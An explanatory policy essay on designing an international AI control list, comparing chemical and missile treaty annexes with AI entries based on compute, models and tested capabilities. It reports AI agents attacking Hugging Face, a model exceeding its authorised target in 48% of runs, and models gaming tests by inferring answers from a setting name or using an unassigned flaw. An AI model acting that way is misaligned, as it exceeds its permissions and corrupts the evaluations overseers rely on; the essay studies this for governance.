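# What an AI control list should name: capabilities, models, training methods, data or compute

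## What a control list does and what an AI list could name

A control list is the part of an international agreement that names the things the agreement's duties apply to. It usually sits in an annex, which members can usually amend by a simpler procedure than the one for the main text. Governments have long used such lists for toxic chemicals, missile parts and nuclear equipment. No such international list seems to exist yet for artificial intelligence. The closest equivalents are draft treaties by researchers and regional and national laws, such as the EU's AI Act, which has an annex of amendable criteria.

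If governments negotiated an AI list, its drafters would have to decide early what kind of thing an entry should name. The five serious candidates are a dataset, a training method, an amount of computation, a particular model, and a dangerous model capability. The choice determines who can check an entry, how easily a developer can evade it, and how soon it stops covering what its drafters intended.

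### How an annex gives an agreement its force

Many agreements consist mostly of procedure. States promise to report certain activities, to consult when one of them is worried, and to meet every few years for a review. Without a list, a promise to report "dangerous AI systems" commits states to little, because each government decides for itself what is dangerous. A list defines which systems they must report, and each new entry expands that obligation without changing the agreement's main text.

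The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one procedure for amending the treaty and a shorter one for changing its Annex on Chemicals. Under *Article XV*, an amendment needs a special conference, which at least a third of the member states must support. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it. For a change to the annex, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that runs the convention, has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the organisation's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends adoption and no state objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved. If a state objects, the conference of all members decides at its next session. An approved change normally binds every member 180 days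 after the approval is announced, without further ratification.

Members first used this route in 2019, a year after a novichok nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. ITV News' *Novichok added to banned list of chemical weapons after Salisbury poisoning* (2019) quoted the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, calling the change the first update in the annex's history. According to CBW Events (2019), Russia and Burundi each objected to one of the Council's two decisions, which sent both decisions to the full conference.

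A few added lines of chemical nomenclature created new duties for states. The convention has no special rules for declaring a newly listed chemical, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), so the OPCW's staff applied the existing rules for Schedule 1, the strictest part of the list. From 7 June 2020, states had to notify the OPCW of any transfer of the new chemicals. A state that was already working with one of them at an undeclared site, and meant to continue in 2021, had to declare the site by 2 October 2020 and then admit inspectors as soon as possible.

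But a list can go out of date even when the procedure for updating it is easy. Twenty-two years passed between the convention's entry into force and that first update. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, also left open whether the amendment had solved the underlying dispute over compliance or only masked it for a while. The risk of an outdated list is greater when every member must agree to changes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia blocked updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods by consensus.

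A list can also become binding law without a treaty behind it. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement among states that restrict missile exports, and each government applies its guidelines through national legislation. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists the MTCR annex of 14 March 2024 as one source of that year's changes to the EU's export control list. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the European Commission put the new EU list into force on 15 November 2025, after a two-month period for objections and about twenty months after the date of the MTCR annex.

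### One entry taken apart

An entry has three parts: what it names, the criterion for falling under it, and the duty that follows. For example, Item 13 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedule 1, one of four items that members added in 2019, names a family of novichok agents. The criterion is molecular structure. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) describes a chemical core with several side chains, most of which may have up to ten carbon atoms. It lists two members of the family with their registry numbers, but only as examples. The duty comes from the item's place in Schedule 1 rather than from its text, because the convention applies its strictest declaration and inspection rules to everything on that schedule.

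The reason for putting an item on a control list differs from the criterion used to identify it afterwards. The guidelines for Schedule 1 in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* call for judgement about whether anyone has used a chemical as a weapon, how toxic it is, how closely it resembles chemicals already on the schedule, and whether it has much peaceful use. Experts and diplomats make that judgement once, when they add the chemical, and inspectors then only have to identify the molecule. Much of the difficulty of writing an AI list lies in finding something similarly simple to check, so that people only have to argue about danger when they list an item.

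The same annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that the ban covers any chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on the schedules. A novichok weapon was therefore already illegal in 2018, and listing novichoks added the duty to declare them and the right to inspect.

### Chemicals by identity, missiles by performance

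The chemical schedules name substances. Some items, such as ricin, are a single substance with one registry number, while others are families that cover many substances. The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023, of which 84 fall under the 2019 additions.

The missile list, by contrast, starts with what a rocket can do. Item 1.A.1 of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers any complete rocket system that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The item applies regardless of what the rocket consists of or what its maker calls it, and it expressly includes both ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles.

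A performance entry like this needs a lot of supporting text. The drafters defined range as the maximum distance the design allows with full tanks, on the trajectory that maximises distance, in a standard atmosphere without wind. Operational restrictions do not count, so an exporter cannot avoid the control by promising to fly a rocket only 250 kilometres. "Capable of" means suitable for a purpose, whether or not anyone has configured the item for it. The definition of payload has separate technical notes for ballistic missiles, space launchers, sounding rockets, cruise missiles and other drones. A rocket can also carry less and fly further, or the reverse, so governments must take that trade-off into account when they review an export. Item 19.A.1 covers rockets that reach 300 kilometres with a smaller payload. Under the MTCR guidelines, governments apply "a strong presumption to deny" to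 exports of the 500-kilogram systems and generally judge those with smaller payloads case by case.

Besides setting performance criteria, the missile annex lists gyroscopes, special steels and propellants. A 2018 revision added one more named propellant chemical (Murphy, 2018). A single list can therefore combine several units of control (the kinds of thing an entry names), and an AI list could do the same.

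### The five AI candidates, in the order in which they arise

The model behind a typical chatbot today consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that applies them. To answer a question, the code turns the text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and turns the result into the next word or piece of a word. It then repeats the process for the one after that. Running a finished model this way is called inference, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged.

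Developers set a model's weights through training rather than by hand. They typically start from random values, feed the model a passage of text, compare its guess at the next word with the real one, and shift the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a model that can write, translate and program. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. It stresses that the result is largely opaque, because engineers cannot tell from inspecting the weights how the model will act in a new situation.

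Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is the usual measure of the run's size. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Scher and colleagues cite about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

Training rarely ends with the first long run. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually with a small, specialised dataset and far less compute, and it can add abilities or remove safeguards. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. The new model gains some of the older one's abilities, although its developer may never have seen the older one's weights or training data. Both techniques cause problems for several kinds of control list entry, because they produce a capable model without repeating the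 work that made the original.

An evaluation tests what the finished model can do under stated conditions. Testers might give it a set of biology questions, or a computer network to break into, and score the results. The score depends partly on how they run the test, since even rewording the instructions can shift it noticeably.

The candidates are ordered by their place in the development of a model. Data, methods and compute go into training, training produces a model, and capabilities are what the model can do. The wordings in the table are invented to show what an entry of each kind might look like.

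| Unit of control | An entry might read | Earliest point at which it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A named collection of data on dangerous viruses | Before training |
| Training method | A specified technique for training models to plan | Before or during training |
| Training compute | Any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Before training, from the developer's plans |
| Model | The weights of one named release | Once the weights exist |
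| Capability | Any model that passes a stated test of hacking skill | After testing |

All five have some precedent in existing proposals or practice. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that most set a threshold for training compute. Some researchers wanted to add other measures, including the model's architecture and training algorithms, the amount and quality of its data, and its estimated capabilities. Treaty proposals name specific models less often, but a single named item is the oldest kind of control list entry.

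The five categories overlap. The draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines the methods used to create frontier models broadly enough to include selecting and generating training data. It excludes prompting, which means giving better instructions to a finished model, because prompting does not change the weights. The treaty leaves some definitions, such as the exact meaning of "AI chip", to an annex that has not been written yet.

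Entries lower in the table are closer to the harm that worries governments, but further from the point when governments could still prevent the model from being built. A stored dataset does no harm by itself. A capability may be exactly what the drafters fear, but by the time a test reveals it, the weights exist and somebody may have copied them. The missile regime largely avoids this problem because engineers can estimate a rocket's range from its design. There is no comparable way to calculate a model's specific capabilities from a planned training run.

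### Four questions to put to each candidate

Drafters should be able to define an entry clearly enough that two competent people in different countries, given the same text and the same object, would agree on whether the entry covers it. A molecular structure meets this standard well. Payload also meets it, but only with several pages of notes.

*Can outsiders verify it?* A definition is of little use to a suspicious state that cannot check compliance. Wasil and colleagues contrast the OPCW, which can send inspectors, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which breached that convention, stayed secret until defectors exposed it.

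A developer could get around a control list entry by changing whatever the entry names while keeping what made it dangerous. The chemical schedules guard against this by listing whole families, so lengthening a side chain by one carbon atom does not free a nerve agent from control. The missile annex also guards against this by not counting self-imposed limits on range.

An entry can go out of date by missing new dangers or by covering things that have become ordinary. The novichoks were missing from the chemical weapons schedules until 2020. Old export limits on computer performance came to cover everyday machines as computers got faster.

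### Why the duty matters as much as the unit

The answers to these questions depend on what an entry obliges people to do. A crude criterion is acceptable for a duty to notify. If it covers a harmless project, the developer fills in a form, and the authority reviews the project and takes no further action. If a prohibition covers the same project, the developer has to stop useful work and will have good reason to contest the entry.

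The Chemical Weapons Convention sets higher thresholds for more burdensome obligations, even when the chemical is the same. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the category with the widest industrial use, the declaration threshold is 30 tonnes a year, while routine inspection starts only above 200 tonnes. For Schedule 2, guidance from the UK government (2025) puts the declaration thresholds at one tenth of the inspection thresholds.

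Scher and colleagues do something similar for AI. Their draft agreement would leave training runs below 10²² FLOP alone, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and prohibit anything larger. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities, so they set both thresholds low. A low threshold is easier to defend for monitoring than for prohibition, since the prohibition would stop new runs of a size that several existing models have already exceeded.

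Capability tests also make errors, mostly by overstating danger. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. A pass might therefore be reason enough to notify other governments and investigate further, but it would be weak grounds for a ban.

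Notification can also do harm, because reports can reveal commercial or military secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a verification proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for proprietary information. Still, the stricter the duty attached to an entry, the more pressure there tends to be to relax it, as happened in the missile regime. Large drones fall under the same 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre rule as rockets, with the same presumption against export. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States decided in July 2020 to treat some drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the milder category, partly to increase sales. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), the assistant secretary of state in charge, defended the decision as a responsible way of implementing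 the presumption. The drone item in the 2024 edition of the annex still has no speed limit.

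## Dangerous capabilities: how an entry would be written

A capability entry would resemble the missile regime's range-and-payload rule. It would cover any model that can do a stated thing, regardless of who built it or how they trained it. A dangerous capability here means an ability to cause severe harm or to help a person cause it. AI companies already write rules of this kind for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, covers twelve company policies, nine of which set capability thresholds, mostly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

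### Ability, tendency and risk

General ability is how well a model does across a wide range of tasks, such as exam questions, programming and mathematics. A dangerous capability is narrower, such as the ability to break into a company's network. The two tend to rise together, but a model with a high average score across many subjects may still be unable to break into a network.

A capability also differs from a tendency (researchers often write "propensity"), which is what a model does without being asked. After its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet OpenAI also reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity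 test. By these figures, an entry about hacking skill would certainly cover Astra, but an entry about tendencies would cover Sol and not Astra.

For misuse, a model's capabilities are a better criterion than its tendencies, because a human attacker supplies the intention and further training can change the tendencies. Drafters who worry about models attacking systems unprompted would need to measure both. Company policies sometimes blur the two. Microsoft's lowest risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as METR reproduces it, includes any model that does not respond to questions about such attacks. A model that has the relevant knowledge but refuses to share it could therefore count as low risk until somebody removed the refusals by fine-tuning.

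Risk is the likelihood and severity of actual harm, which depends not only on the model but also on who can use it, what they want, and how well their targets defend themselves. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence about risk, but it doesn't show that either model lacks hacking skill. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also distinguishes capabilities from risk. Companies that sign it must define their risk tiers by capabilities, and they may add tendencies and estimates of risk. Inspectors can repeat a hacking test, but they can't use a laboratory test to find out how many people would attempt an attack. Judgements about risk therefore fit better in governments'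 decisions to add an entry than in the entry itself, as is the case for chemicals.

### From "significant uplift" to a test

Microsoft's policy concerns a model's ability to provide "significant capability uplift" to someone trying to develop and deploy one of those weapons. Uplift is how much more the person can do with the model than without it. The wording leaves open who the person is, what they would otherwise have used, and how much uplift is significant.

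OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is more specific. It refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for a novice with a basic relevant technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. Without that fixed year, each new model could be slightly more helpful than the last and none would ever cross the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, also described the person being helped, giving an undergraduate science degree as an example. But neither company put a number on "meaningful" or "significantly". If a model raised novices' success at a laboratory task from 10% to 15%, two competent evaluators could disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

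Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as flexible while the science is immature. This is reasonable for a company that interprets its own rule. In an agreement between rivals, however, each government would interpret the thresholds in its own favour, and the annex would no longer give them a common definition.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives a more exact statement of a capability. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate assumes that the model can use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task and that the tasks resemble those in the institute's test set.

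The entry in the table is invented but follows the same approach. The task, the 20 hours and the token budget come from a network-attack test that the institute uses, and the other figures are illustrative.

| What the entry fixes | Loose wording | Specified wording |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Cyberattacks" | Take over the whole simulated network in a named version of a 32-step test |
| Human baseline | None | An expert needs about 20 hours |
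| Harness (the software that gives a model tools and memory) | None | A named program with a fixed set of tools |
| Elicitation (the testers' effort to get the model's best performance) | None | 100 million tokens per run, after two weeks spent improving the instructions |
| Attempts | None | 100 separate runs |
| Pass mark | "Significant" | Full takeover in at least half of the runs |

Each row involves a choice that can decide whether the entry covers a model. For example, the institute tests hacking in two main ways, and the same model gets different results on each. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the AI Security Institute in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. These exercises test skills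 in isolation, so the institute also built The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network in the table. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network from start to finish, but it did so in only 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

Even a realistic task can measure something other than the skill it is named for. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. Neither simulation has active defenders or penalises the model for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, and that its performance against well-defended ones is unknown. An entry would have to describe the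 defences as carefully as the missile annex describes a rocket's trajectory.

Governments can use the human baseline to judge how hard a task is, but it is often a rough estimate. In the institute's set of shorter hacking tasks, testers timed human experts on just over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The six longest tasks have few timings. "Human level" can also mean several things on one test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that humans can solve every game. It sets its baseline at the median number of moves among people who completed a level, which excludes those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average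 human tester scored 48% on the public games. An entry for models that "match humans" could therefore have a pass mark of 100% or 48%.

Elicitation raises a similar problem because it has no natural stopping point. The AI Security Institute keeps its limit for the shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates the models' abilities. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. On the simulated networks, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. A richer attacker could use more tokens, so setting a token limit in an entry means assuming how much an attacker can spend.

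The tools a model can use also affect its results. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled many runs on a hard mathematics test and found that ChatGPT Agent, the only model with a web search tool, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. For a later version of the test, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* specifies a limit of a million tokens, a forced answer after 660,000, 30 seconds for each piece of code, and the version numbers of eight software libraries. A control list entry would need roughly that much supporting text.

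### Three successes in ten

Suppose an entry covered any model that can take over The Last Ones in at least half of its attempts. In April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10. In May the institute reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. The entry would appear to cover only the later version.

Ten runs are too few to support either conclusion. The entry concerns the model's underlying success rate, which is the share of runs in which it would succeed if testers could repeat the test indefinitely, and ten runs only estimate that rate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result. For three successes, the interval runs from the rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time to the rate at which three or fewer would occur equally rarely. This is the Clopper-Pearson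 method, which assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Version of Mythos Preview | Successes | 95% interval for the underlying rate | If the underlying rate were exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Three or fewer successes: 17% chance |
| May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Six or more successes: 38% chance |

Both intervals contain 50%, so neither result settles whether the model meets the pass mark. You can check the last column by counting sequences of ten coin tosses. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 176 have three heads or fewer and 386 have six or more. The improvement between the versions could also be luck. If they were equally good and won nine of the twenty runs between them, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower provides better evidence of improvement, since the later version solved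 it in 3 of 10 runs and the earlier one never did.

With ten runs, only zero, one, nine or ten successes would rule out an underlying success rate of 50%. If a model succeeded in 60% of its runs, testers would need slightly more than 100 runs before the confidence interval was entirely above the 50% pass mark. At 100 million tokens per run, testing one model for one entry would use over ten billion tokens.

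Drafters could accept the uncertainty and decide in advance whether the entry covers a model whose interval includes 50%. If it does, both versions of Mythos Preview fall under it. If it doesn't, neither does. Covering such models suits a duty to notify, and excluding them suits a prohibition, for the reasons that apply to crude criteria generally.

A pass mark of one half may be the wrong standard anyway, because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An entry could therefore cover any model that succeeds at least once in ten runs. But a model with an underlying success rate of 5% would meet that standard 40% of the time, so the result for weaker models would depend heavily on chance.

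### One score from many benchmarks

Writing a separate test for every danger is slow. One alternative is to measure general ability and treat very able models as potentially dangerous. The EU's AI Act does something like this by placing extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. One ground for that classification is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to express that definition as a number.

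The worked example uses 33 models and four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). MMLU-Pro has ten-option multiple-choice questions, GPQA-Diamond has questions that can take an expert over half an hour, MATH level 5 has hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. The calculation has four steps.

1. Put the benchmarks on a common scale. For each one, subtract the average over all 33 models and divide by a measure of how widely the scores vary.
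2. Treat each model as a point in a space with four axes, one per benchmark, and find the direction along which the points spread out most. This direction is the first principal component, and the method is principal components analysis. The direction gives each benchmark a weight.
3. Multiply each model's rescaled results by the weights and add them up.
4. Choose a reference model and use its total as the threshold.

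For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. The table gives each benchmark's weight, which includes the rescaling, and GPT-4o's results as fractions between 0 and 1.

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
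| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The last column adds up to 6.23. Subtracting a constant of 5.25, which accounts for the averages subtracted in the first step, gives GPT-4o a score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Nine of the 33 models reach that threshold. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94 and would have reached it with about 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-Diamond.

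The proposal tests models in stages to save money. A model needs no further testing if it scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro or, at the next stage, below 40% on GPQA-Diamond or below 45% on MATH level 5. The remaining models take the rest of the tests, including costlier ones in which they act as software engineers. These percentages are illustrative too.

The method takes few resources, and its rankings are fairly stable. The first component accounts for 69% of the variation between the models. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark, the agreement between the new ranking and the old was between 0.91 and 0.93, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

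That stability also shows why the score can miss a narrow skill. HumanEval is the only programming test of the four, and removing it hardly changes the ranking, so the ranking is a poor guide to programming skill. An imaginary specialist model with a perfect HumanEval result but only 40% on MMLU-Pro, 30% on GPQA-Diamond and 25% on MATH level 5 would score −0.67, far below the threshold, and the staged procedure would have dismissed it after the first test. None of the four benchmarks measures hacking or work with biological viruses, and Hobbhahn and colleagues caution that programming tests would not help in assessing biological capabilities.

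Adding a virology test to the basket might not fix this. Principal components analysis gives more weight to benchmarks whose results rise and fall together. If one specialist model excelled at virology while the general models did not, the new test would correlate weakly with the others and receive a small weight. The authority could set the weights by hand, as a simplified version of the proposal allows, but poor mathematics results could still offset good virology results in the average.

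There is still a reasonable case for general scores. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the AI Security Institute's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in areas such as autonomy and programming. If so, a general score is a sensible way to decide which models to test for hacking first. But it would overlook small specialist models, so drafters would need separate entries for them.

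An international list would have more trouble with the threshold. Because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold every six months and raising it as models improve. Changing the reference model from GPT-4o to o1-preview would reduce the number of models above the threshold from nine to two, out of 33. The seven models that left the list would be just as capable of harm as before. A fixed standard for a specific danger avoids this problem. For example, a missile that can fly 300 kilometres stays on the missile list even when others can fly 3,000.

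The study also shows that test conditions can distort a model's ranking. DeepSeek-R1 came third from the bottom, behind much smaller and older models, because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues noticed the fault and present their table only as a demonstration. An authority that applied the formula mechanically would have cleared one of the stronger models in the sample.

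### How a capability entry ages

In results ARC Prize published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, on the same ARC-AGI-3 games and with the same weights. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. If an entry set a pass mark of 80%, Astra would meet it in the Provider Adapter harness but not in the Standard one. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning switched off.

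OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's result on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. After Astra's launch, press reports carelessly compared Astra's 99.9% from one harness with Sol's 7.8% from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes these comparisons, including TNW's own.

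ARC Prize now reports both figures because the Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, while the provider's harness is closer to what customers, including attackers, would use. For a dangerous capability, the figure from the provider's harness matters more. But a company can improve its harness at any time, so a model that was outside the entry at release could meet the criterion after a software update, with no further training. If the entry fixed the harness permanently, its test would gradually come to understate what the same model can do in practice.

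Tests can also turn out to be wrong. FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level mathematics problems, on which GPT-5 Pro once held the record with 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation found a fault in its grading of one problem and in the wording of another, and adjusted several models' scores. In May it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version of June changed 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. A model that did the mathematics correctly could have lost marks on those 19 problems.

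Three months later, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. Harder tests already exist. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gave each AI system a budget of $300 per problem to attempt 68 unsolved problems, and Astra scored 3%. Astra's result under an entry would therefore have depended heavily on which of these tests the entry named.

Programming tests have fared worse this year. In February 2026, OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test that it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a main reason, meaning that problems from the test increasingly appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but then audited that test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The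 Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement, and that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records. OpenAI warns that such flaws can distort safety decisions, including those under its own framework of capability thresholds. The Joint Research Centre's 2025 proposal had included a subset of SWE-bench Verified in its recommended basket.

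A test can no longer rank the leading models once they all score close to full marks. This is less serious for a control list than for a ranking, because a fixed pass mark only has to separate models that can do the task from models that can't. The pass mark becomes a problem later, when small, cheap models also pass and defenders have adapted to the attack being tested. The AI Security Institute expects its undefended test networks to become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the most capable models, and is planning new ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions.

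The amendment procedure for chemicals would probably be too slow for AI capabilities. If every stage of the simplified route took its full time, a change would need 420 days to take effect. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend. At that rate the length would grow almost eightfold in 420 days, though the institute does not present the trend as a forecast. Drafters could keep the capability, the human baseline and the pass mark in the annex, and let a technical body replace the test and the harness more quickly. They would also need a rule for models that met the criterion on a test later found to be faulty. Removing all of these models at once would also lift controls on the dangerous ones, so it would be safer to keep each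 model on the list until it has taken the replacement test.

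## Dangerous capabilities: whether other states could trust the test

A capability entry can only bind rival governments if each believes the tests of the other's models. If a government announces that its newest model failed the test and is therefore outside the list, four things have to hold before the other government can accept that the model lacks the ability:

1. The model that took the test is the one the developer actually has.
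2. The testers drew out everything the model can do.
3. Neither the model nor its developer held anything back.
4. Both sides could run the test and share the result without giving away secrets or endangering anyone.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are fairly hopeful about ensuring that the right model is tested and that secrets are protected, which they regard as narrow technical problems. They expect effective tests to require long scientific work.

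### Why a pass proves more than a failure

If a model breaks into a well-protected computer in a fair test, it has the ability to do so, even if the testers could have given it better instructions or it could have tried harder. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused the task or had too little time or the wrong tools. To rule out the ability completely, testers would have to try every way of using the model, including ways that nobody has invented yet.

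OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. In one test, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and exploit them without expert help. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to attack the official release.

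A pass can mislead too, if the test didn't require the ability it was meant to measure. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the hacking test, but it once failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and broke in through that one. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws in training inflated the score. In a biology test, some earlier versions of the model worked out from the name of a software setting how many answers were correct.

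Testers can allow for the uncertainty by counting doubtful results against the model. For example, OpenAI uses a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63%) but refused or only partly answered 16 others. When OpenAI counts those 16 as correct, the score rises to 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores. Applied here, that method would give about 86% (38 of 44). A control-list entry with a threshold of 80% would therefore need a rule for refusals, or a right to test a version of the model without its safety training.

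### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two hacking thresholds, High and Critical. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also meets it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

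OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had not shown that Astra met either condition, but it paused internal work with the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

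OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the definite finding 25 days later. The company doubted ExploitBench, so it had built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. These results and the experts' tests on a browser and an operating system convinced OpenAI that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later and restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group.

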